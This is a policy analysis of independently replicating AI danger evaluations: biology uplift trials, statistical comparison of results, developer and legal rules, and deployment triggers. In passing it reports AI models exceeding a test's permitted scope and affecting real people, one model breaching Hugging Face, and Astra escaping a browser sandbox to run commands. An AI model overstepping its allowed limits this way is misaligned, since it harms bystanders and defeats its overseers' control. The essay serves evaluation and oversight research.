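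This power proved important within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Although the assessors saw more than in the October review, the public can check less of what they saw. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust METR's judgement rather than repeat the work.

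Given these cases, a second evaluation should count as independent only if the evaluator is free to publish its verdict whatever it is, to say that material was redacted, and to explain whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive, such as which developer's unreleased model it is testing, to the researchers involved, who refer to it by code name. The AI Security Institute gives one code name to each company and another to each testing exercise. These measures protect trade secrets and dangerous details and keep test questions out of circulation, but they may also keep a third team from learning what the second one did. If a body that both sides trust held a sealed copy of the methods, a later team could at least repeat the test.

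### The case for developer-run tests

Developers have good arguments for doing much of the testing themselves. Their staff know the model's quirks and can test it during training, weeks or months before outsiders see it. The British institute has struggled with short testing windows before release. It considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model, but said that how similar the proxy would have to be was an open question. Developers can also afford the computing time for long runs, and few outside organisations have the expertise to take over.

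Outside testing also carries risks. The institute was running the test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope and affected real people, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. The institute has since changed its practice on internet access. Each additional team that handles a model without safeguards adds another place where something can go wrong. Anthropic's four incidents show that a developer's own evaluations can fail in the same way, so these risks are more a reason to run fewer, better-secured tests than a reason to prefer any particular tester.

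The developer's interest also matters more when the company reports that its model is safe, because that is the result it wants. A report of danger usually goes against the company's commercial interest, so there is little reason to wait for outsiders before acting on it. Outside effort is scarce, and most of it should go to safety findings on which a release depends.

Outsiders can check a developer's tests without repeating all of them. Suppose a developer submits results for 200 tasks, and an outside team reruns ten chosen at random. If the developer mishandled 40 of the 200, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it mishandled only ten, the chance would be about 41%. Expecting a check would also lead the developer to run all 200 tasks more carefully, because it wouldn't know which ten the outsiders would pick. But rerunning a sample can reveal only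 mistakes and dishonesty in how the tests were carried out. If all 200 tasks set the same token limit and it is too low, the ten reruns will match the developer's results, and both teams will underestimate the model.

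## Reading biology uplift trials that disagree

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether AI models help people with biology tasks that a weapon-maker might need. Some found no measurable benefit, while others found large gains. The trials used different models, tasks and participants, so two results can disagree without either being wrong.

### The first trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which biology experts and students worked alone to find key information for a defined misuse scenario. Some used only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

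*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research institute RAND in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models. According to the certification company AI CERTs, each team had three people and up to 80 hours. Judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and access to a model lowered the average score by 0.22 points. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

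Walsh (2024) warned that both teams might have overstated their conclusions. RAND, for example, had tested only whether people could produce a plan. The same caution applies to alarming results from written trials.

### Later trials on paper and on screen

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had run one the year before. Anthropic described its trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

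The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. People with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and people with the stronger Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. The uncertainty supports that decision, because Anthropic does not define its ± figures and the 95% interval for the ratio includes 2.8 under each of three possible readings. The interval is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 if the figures are standard deviations across about nine people, 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% margins on the averages, and 0.8 to 7.5 if they are standard errors.

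No result could have reached the upper limit of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices for the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They were right about 5% of the time with only the internet, and just over 17% of the time with several models from the first half of 2025. The models had their usual safeguards, but about 90% of the people using them gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

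Zhang and colleagues summarise the gain as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success in one group by the odds in the other. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The gap between the two measures is larger when success is common. If half the control group succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 50% to 81%, a factor of only 1.6.

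The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the models alone often did better still. On one set, a virology design task, the models gave no advantage (53% with them, 58% without). Everyone doing that task had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the search work that a model would have helped with most.

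Trials of newer models have mostly compared them with other models. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model in a virology trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a small trial that compared written plans made with its open model Beam and with another open model, Kimi K3. This kind of trial can show whether a release adds to the danger from existing models, but not how much more either model helps than the internet alone.

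### Trials in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had worked with OpenAI on evaluations that measured only written tasks. It then ran a pilot trial in a laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

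An exact test gives this difference a p-value of about 0.5. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports three successes in the control group, while its counts for individual attempts add up to two.

Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025 with the research group Active Site. They assigned 76 novices to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that used harmless materials and stood in for steps in building a virus. The Frontier Model Forum and two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, paid for the trial and advised on parts of the design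 but had no authority over it.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 between these rates, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The other outcomes look better for the models. The group using them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant in the full sample. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without. People with the models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people reached the step with the models than without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this pattern as a positive trend.

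After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. It estimates that the models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. This is probably the best single summary of the trial because it uses much more of the data than the nine completions, though the lack of advance planning is a weakness.

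### Which trials asked the same question

Two trials can replicate each other only if they have similar participants, tasks and comparison groups, and use models of similar strength.

The 2024 trials by OpenAI and RAND come close to replicating each other. Both tested GPT-4-generation models on planning and information-gathering, though OpenAI studied individuals and RAND studied teams. Their agreement is modest evidence that those models gave little help with written work. Anthropic's 2025 result does not contradict them, because Anthropic tested Opus 4, a much stronger model.

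Anthropic, by contrast, used nearly the same test on successive models and estimated uplifts of 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Newer models appear to help more, but the estimates come from small groups, and Deloitte had updated its marking rubric before producing the figure for Sonnet 3.7. None of the estimates independently confirms another.

Anthropic's trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues support each other better. Different teams gave mid-2025 models to people working on paper or on screen, and both found a large benefit over using the internet. The sizes of the effects can't confirm each other, because one trial graded plans while the other measured accuracy on set questions, and effects from groups as small as Anthropic's tend to be inflated. Together, the trials still provide better evidence that models help with written biology than either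 does alone.

Los Alamos and Hong and colleagues studied nearly the same question in the laboratory, using different tasks and models one generation apart. But the pilot is too small to confirm or refute anything.

The trials by Hong and by Zhang disagree most visibly. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the pair, calls both randomised controlled trials, though ten of Zhang's participants alternated between conditions in a fixed order. Both trials tested novices using mostly the same generation of models, so model strength is unlikely to explain the gap. Safeguards don't explain it either, because they were on in Zhang's trial, which found the larger benefit, while the safety classifiers were off in Hong's.

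The most obvious remaining difference is the task. Time may also matter, since Hong's control group had 156 hours to find the answers online. Skill with AI may matter too, since some of Zhang's participants had experience writing prompts, whereas Hong's had a four-hour course. Because of these differences, we cannot tell from these two trials how much of the gap comes from moving to a laboratory.

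### Testing whether two results conflict

The way to judge whether two studies conflict is to compare their estimates on the same scale. A common mistake is to infer a conflict because one result is statistically significant and the other is not. The table uses odds ratios, all calculated from the published counts except Zhang's. The last column gives the smallest odds ratio that each trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

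| Trial and outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Smallest detectable odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, correct answers | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | about 2 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 0.78 (0.20 to 3.0) | about 3.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 1.79 (0.92 to 3.5) | about 2.3 |
| Los Alamos, whole task at first attempt | 6.0 (0.4 to 100) | none |

(Hong's test was one-sided at the 5% level; the other rows assume two-sided tests at that level. The Anthropic and RAND trials are missing because they scored plans instead of counting successes.)

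The Los Alamos trial detected no effect because it was small. Even if 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone and everyone succeeded with a model, a trial with five people in each arm would have only a 74% chance of a significant result.

To test whether two results conflict, take the natural logarithm of each odds ratio and divide the difference by its standard error. The standard errors are 0.245 for Zhang's result and 0.691 for Hong's main outcome, so

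(ln 4.16 − ln 0.78)/√(0.245² + 0.691²) = 1.68/0.73 = 2.3,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The two results therefore differ by more than chance would usually produce, even though their intervals overlap between 2.63 and 3.0. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of agreement, because both true values would have to lie near the ends of their intervals.

The laboratory trials, by contrast, have odds ratios that look far apart, at 6.0 and 0.78, but are statistically compatible. The same calculation gives a p-value of 0.20, and a gap this large is not surprising when one trial has ten participants.

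If two trials address the same question, a reader can pool them by weighting each result by one over its squared standard error. Pooling Los Alamos with Hong's main outcome gives an odds ratio of about 1.1, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.9. The Los Alamos pilot gets only 19% of the weight, but it moves the estimate from a slight decrease in success to a slight increase. The interval is approximate because there were so few successes.

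Pooling Hong with Zhang would give a precise-looking odds ratio of about 3.5. However, 89% of the weight would come from Zhang's result, and it isn't useful to average performance at answering questions on a screen with performance at completing laboratory work.

### Whether a null result excludes the effect that matters

Hong and colleagues planned their trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% in the share of participants who finished the core tasks. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters expected a rise from 12% to 27%. Only 6.6% of the control group finished, so the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

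However, once the results are in, the confidence intervals matter more than the statistical power. The table compares them with two limits, the 10-point rise used in the invented uplift trial and the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic treated as acceptable. Anthropic's limit was for written plans, so it is only a rough guide here.

| Outcome in Hong's trial | Difference in success rates, in points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | Excludes a 10-point rise? | Excludes a 2.8-fold rise? |
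|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | yes | yes |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | no | yes |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | no | yes |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | yes | yes |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | no | no |
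| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | no | no |

None of these differences is significant, but under either limit the main outcome would pass as a safety finding and the result for virus production would not.

The choice between percentage points and ratios matters most for rare outcomes. If 1,000 people attempted a task and the success rate rose from 1% to 3%, the rise would be only 2 percentage points, but successes would triple from 10 to 30. For a rare and catastrophic outcome, the ratio is closer to what decision-makers care about. Ratios are less useful when success is common. More than half of Hong's control group grew cells, so no model could have doubled that rate, and excluding a 2.8-fold rise there is uninformative.

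If the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve, the published interval for the Bayesian estimate implies about a 13% chance that the models more than double success on a typical task, and about a 1.5% chance that they multiply it by more than 2.8. If developers restrict models when the chance of a dangerous rise exceeds the 4.8% threshold, one that considers a doubling dangerous should restrict these models, while one worried only by a 2.8-fold rise could release them. At the stricter 1% threshold, both should restrict them.

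Readers therefore need evidence from outside the trial to judge what size of effect matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it gives some idea of how laboratory uplift relates to harm. If the relationship is roughly right, Hong's main result rules out an effect of that size for mid-2025 models, but not a smaller increase in a very large risk.

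A larger repeat of the trial could narrow the range, but it would need about 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, even with Hong's one-sided test. Measuring an intermediate step that more novices reach would take fewer people, but researchers would have to show that reaching it brings someone closer to causing harm.

### Does the laboratory null make written tests look alarmist?

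Hong's result could mean that written tests exaggerate the danger. Mid-2025 models helped Zhang's novices outscore experts on on-screen tests, but similar models did not help Hong's novices complete the core tasks in the lab. People in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* had already suggested that the usual evaluations may miss physical bottlenecks.

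Some of the details do not fit the account that hands-on skill is the barrier models cannot help with. The largest gain was in growing cells, where models should have helped least, because the task depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The models gave no measurable advantage in assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of desk work. They often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Part of the null result in the laboratory therefore comes from errors in the models' answers, which a better model could avoid without any new way of teaching manual skill.

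The rival interpretation is that the trial tested models that are now old, with people who used them badly. Four in ten participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. In reflections published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out that such trials measure the model and its users together, and that it can take others months to build tools that make a model more useful. Newer models also score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written troubleshooting questions on which experts average 22%. The leading model scored 44% when the test came out, and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

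These arguments show that a larger effect is possible, but not that it exists. Higher scores on a written test are weak evidence of more help in the laboratory, since strong scores in 2025 did not predict the main laboratory result. Heavier users of the models also did not do significantly better at growing cells, although they should have if lack of practice were the main problem. And a critic can dismiss any trial as out of date. Righetti counted four new frontier models released while his trial was running.

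The age of the models matters more for safety findings than for danger findings. If Opus 4 helped novices write better plans, a stronger successor probably does too, unless its safeguards prevent it. But a stronger model might help novices finish laboratory work even if mid-2025 models didn't. Hong's result is a good reason to discount high written scores from 2025 as a measure of what novices could do at the bench. Because none of the laboratory trials described here tested a 2026 model, the result is a poor reason to release one without safeguards.

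It also covers only novices. Righetti notes that testing whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

Hong proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check the faster written tests that developers run before each release. His trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he estimates for the LAB-Bench question set. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder, he writes, since this one took a team of four more than a year.

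Righetti limits the proposal to releases a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it hosts. That excludes models whose weights the developer has published.

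## Writing replication into deployment and pause triggers

Righetti's schedule would produce a laboratory result about every six months. Between results, a developer still has to decide whether to release, restrict or pause each model. It needs a trigger, which is a rule for making that decision from an evaluation result. A trigger can also require another team to repeat the evaluation before or after the decision.

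### What current rules require

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, on a separate schedule from its model releases. The report includes outside evaluations "as appropriate". Anthropic must seek an outside review only if the report is incomplete and covers a model past its AI research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, asks for one. The reviewers have 30 days to comment on the company's reasoning. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

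OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest danger. If a model scores below them, an internal advisory group may recommend no further action. Deeper studies, which can include laboratory trials by outsiders, follow only if the group wants more evidence. But OpenAI also regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, which is hard to reconcile with ending the testing after one round of low scores.

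OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet American and European legal requirements, also makes outside evaluation optional. But OpenAI reports there that it has been more cautious in practice, treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence.

Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" and leaves approval to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". When a model reaches an alert threshold but seems far from the critical level, the company may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too sensitive, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the model is far from the critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, criticises this reliance on internal judgement.

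The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes furthest. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The code also calls for reproducible evaluations. Companies can show that they meet this standard by having outsiders reproduce their results, but they don't have to.

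California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires published frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring replication. It would have made developers keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's model.

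Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also includes audits. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. But an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without rerunning any of them.

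| Rule | Publication | Outside evaluation | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Optional | Yearly, on procedure only |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Report on each covered model | Optional | Not required for evaluations |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No fixed duty to publish results | Optional | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Summaries where necessary; full reports go to the regulator | Required, with two exceptions | Not required |
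| California's SB 53 | Framework and summaries of assessments | Optional, but disclosed | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework | Optional | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework | Optional | Yearly from 2028 |
| White House accord | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

Nothing in the table requires another team to reproduce a result before a release goes ahead or a restriction ends. This may be partly because lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew, as GovAI points out, on the companies' own frameworks, which let the companies decide whether to seek replication.

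### Four triggers compared

The order of testing and acting affects how much harm a trigger prevents. Suppose each model stays in use for 26 weeks before being replaced, and one model in ten is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model causes a loss of f per week, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted causes a loss of 20f per week. Each evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. The developer's result comes first, and any outside repeats arrive weeks later.

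If the developer acts on its own result alone, it restricts 10% of harmless models and releases 20% of dangerous ones for the full 26 weeks. The average cost per model is

0.9 × 0.1 × 26f + 0.1 × 0.2 × 26 × 20f = 2.3f + 10.4f = 12.7f.

The same method gives the cost of the other triggers, in multiples of f:

| Trigger | Repeat takes 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the developer's result alone | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
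| Restrict only after a second danger finding | 24.0 | 29.1 | 35.5 |
| Restrict after one danger finding; lift if two outside teams both find the model safe | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| As above, and also hold back every other model until an outside team finds it safe | 8.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 |

Waiting for a second danger finding leads to by far the largest losses, because dangerous models stay in use while the second team works, and 36% of them never receive two danger findings.

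Restricting a model first and repeating the test eight weeks later cuts the loss from false alarms from 2.3f to 1.0f. But the total loss stays about the same as when acting on one result, because over 80% of it comes from dangerous models that the developer's own test cleared, and nobody retests those under this trigger.

Requiring an outside safety finding before release deals with that larger problem, but here it saves money only if the repeat evaluation takes less than about nine and a half weeks. That limit depends on how much an unrestricted dangerous model costs per week. If it costs 100f, even a 13-week wait costs less than half as much as relying on the developer alone.

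These figures assume that the harm stops as soon as the developer restricts the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't restrict the model, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

Each of the four options can be right in some circumstances. Acting on one result works best when the model has actually completed the dangerous task, because a second team could add little. OpenAI reported in September that Astra, in tests led by experts, found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Astra then ran commands on the machine.

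Acting on one result is most dangerous when the result is reassuring. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

If a temporary restriction already protects the public, it makes sense to wait for two findings of danger before making a decision that is hard to reverse. A developer might want two before permanently abandoning a model.

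Restricting immediately worked fairly well for Astra. OpenAI paused some internal work first and took another 25 days to conclude that the model had reached the Critical level. If the alarm had been false, the pause would have delayed that work by a few weeks. However, OpenAI drew both conclusions itself, and without outside replication a temporary restriction can become permanent or end for commercial reasons. Some precautions have a known overhead. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company now requires for training its most capable models, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

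An independent safety finding is most valuable before a release that the developer can't undo. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI trained them further to see whether an attacker could make them dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Because this was expensive, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results "rather than repeat similar work". The review took several weeks and produced recommendations, but it couldn't show whether another team would have elicited stronger capabilities from the models. Requiring an outside repeat can also backfire. If the second team's elicitation is as weak as the developer's, a dangerous model may be released with two safety findings, which people will trust more than one.

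### What accelerated drug approval shows about deadlines

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug first and confirm its benefit in a later trial. The FDA used this route for aducanumab.

Many of these trials ran late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 applications that the FDA had granted accelerated approval. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*.

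Even after a confirmatory trial failed, withdrawing a drug could take years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker contested the drug's removal, and the FDA didn't withdraw approval until April 2023.

Congress strengthened the rules at the end of 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report progress about every six months, and a company that fails to pursue the trial diligently breaks the law. The FDA also gained a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

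The companies had little reason to hurry, because they could sell the drug until the trial was finished. A provisional release of an AI model would give its developer the same incentive to delay. A provisional restriction reverses that incentive, because the developer loses money until the evaluation is repeated. The repeat could then be rushed or lenient, so the staff who want to sell the model shouldn't choose the evaluators.

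AI developers can also copy the 2022 remedy by booking outside teams and arranging their access before a model sets off an alarm. The trigger should state what happens if a deadline passes, because otherwise the provisional decision stays in force, as it did when drug trials ran late.

### Three decisions by Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards in May 2025, it said it might remove or adjust them if later testing showed the model was below its biology threshold, but it set no deadline. The follow-up assessment in Anthropic's policy at the time was meant to confirm that a model did not need stronger safeguards, so nobody had to check whether the model had actually reached the biology threshold.

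Restricting first was still a sound choice. The new safeguards targeted a narrow set of dangerous requests, so a false alarm would have affected most users very little. Outside evidence on how well novices performed laboratory work with models from that period came only in February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published their trial. If Anthropic had waited for that trial, Opus 4 would have gone without the extra safeguards for nine months, and the main result would then have been null and the result on virus production inconclusive.

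A deadline for replication would have improved the decision. Anthropic could have asked an outside team to repeat its plan-writing trial with larger groups within a few months. Instead, the safeguards had become a standing commitment in Anthropic's policy by July 2026, with exemptions for trusted users, and the trial had not been repeated. Keeping them may well be right for the stronger models that followed, but it does not show that the original finding was correct.

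In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's outside review in June supported the claim that the model was much better at writing exploits, but left the gain in finding flaws unclear. That month, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

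This resembles a trigger that restricts first and checks later, but no rule linked the outside check to Anthropic's next decision. Epoch AI also relied on public evidence instead of running its own evaluation. A written trigger would have treated the two claims separately. The confirmed skill at writing exploits was a reason to keep that function restricted. The evidence on finding flaws was unclear and did not show that opening that function to everyone was safe. However, defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, so restricting this function hinders them more than restricting exploit writing. Anthropic would have had good reason to offer it to more vetted defenders while another team tested it.

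In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its higher biology threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

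This safety finding is the hardest of the three results to repeat, because few people have the expertise and nobody can safely test the complete task. Mowshowitz agrees with the finding but ran no new experiment. His doubt matters more than his agreement, because it concerns how often the tests would miss a dangerous model. Tests designed around gradual progress may miss the most important case, the first model that improves suddenly.

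Anthropic has already handled a similar problem with one of its thresholds for automated AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

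Anthropic could do the same in biology. If a model reaches the higher threshold, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. This would block some legitimate research, but it is a much milder step than a pause, so Anthropic should take it at a lower probability of danger. It could apply the extended protections to each clearly stronger model and narrow them again if an outside team, using its own tests, found them unnecessary.

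### Objections from speed, capacity and stalling

Replicating a large laboratory trial can take longer than a release cycle, but automated tests and red-teaming often take only weeks. Shortening them further can make them worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and said that the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. It is better to start the outside evaluation earlier, for example when a model reaches an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's.

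A successor may also replace the model before the replication is finished. OpenAI considers an update to a model report unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. But a finding that the old model is dangerous usually applies to its successor too. A finding that it is safe does not, but replicating that finding shows how much the developer's procedure tends to miss, and the developer will probably reuse much of that procedure. If an outside team elicits far more capability from the old model than the developer did, the developer should not rely on a low score for the new one until it has improved its elicitation.

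Qualified teams are also scarce. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the outside reviews it wants, and the EU code exempts companies that cannot find an evaluator. Involving more testers also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had reported incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a test. These are good reasons to use outside teams sparingly, but they do not justify a general release without a repeat evaluation. If no team is available, the developer can limit the model to vetted users until one is.

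Finally, people can demand more proof in order to stall. A developer can ask for another study before it restricts a model, and a rival can ask for another study before the developer releases a model. Conditions on publication can also cause delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Waiting makes sense for a security flaw, but without a fixed limit it could keep a finding of dangerous capability from the public for months.

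A trigger can discourage stalling by setting the number of evaluations and their dates in advance. Anyone who wants another evaluation should have to name an error it could expose that the earlier ones could not. If the restriction stays in place during any dispute over the evaluations, the developer doesn't benefit from prolonging it. Rivals still would, so the trigger should also set a deadline for the decision.

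### A sample trigger

This trigger is for one capability threshold and a model that the developer hosts itself. It assumes that a miss is about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

1. Before testing begins, the developer registers the wording of the threshold, the evaluations and the prior probability of danger. The safety committee of its board books three outside teams.
2. If an evaluation gives a danger finding, or the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the chief safety officer restricts the affected functions within 24 hours.
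3. Within seven days, two of the outside teams receive access to the model, including a version without safeguards. Each uses its own tasks and elicitation before it sees the developer's results, and each reports by day 45.
4. If both teams find the model safe, the restriction ends by day 50. If both find danger, it stays until an outside team has tested safeguards that reduce the risk enough.
5. If the two teams disagree, the restriction stays, and the third team has until day 75 to find out why and run its own evaluation. It may discard a result only for a demonstrated fault, such as leaked answers. If one team simply got more out of the model, the higher score counts.
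6. If the developer causes a delay, the later dates move back by the same number of days. If an outside team is late, the committee replaces it. The restriction never ends merely because a deadline has passed.
7. If the developer's own evaluation finds the model safe, only vetted users may have it until one outside team agrees. That team has 45 days. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer needs safety findings from two outside teams.
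8. The chair of the safety committee, whom the developer names publicly, makes the final decision to lift a restriction or allow a general release. The chair publishes the decision and the reasons by day 90, even if the decision is to continue the restriction.

With the error rates used above, a harmless model that set off a false alarm would have an 81% chance of being cleared by both teams. A dangerous model would have a 4% chance, or more if the teams made the same mistakes.

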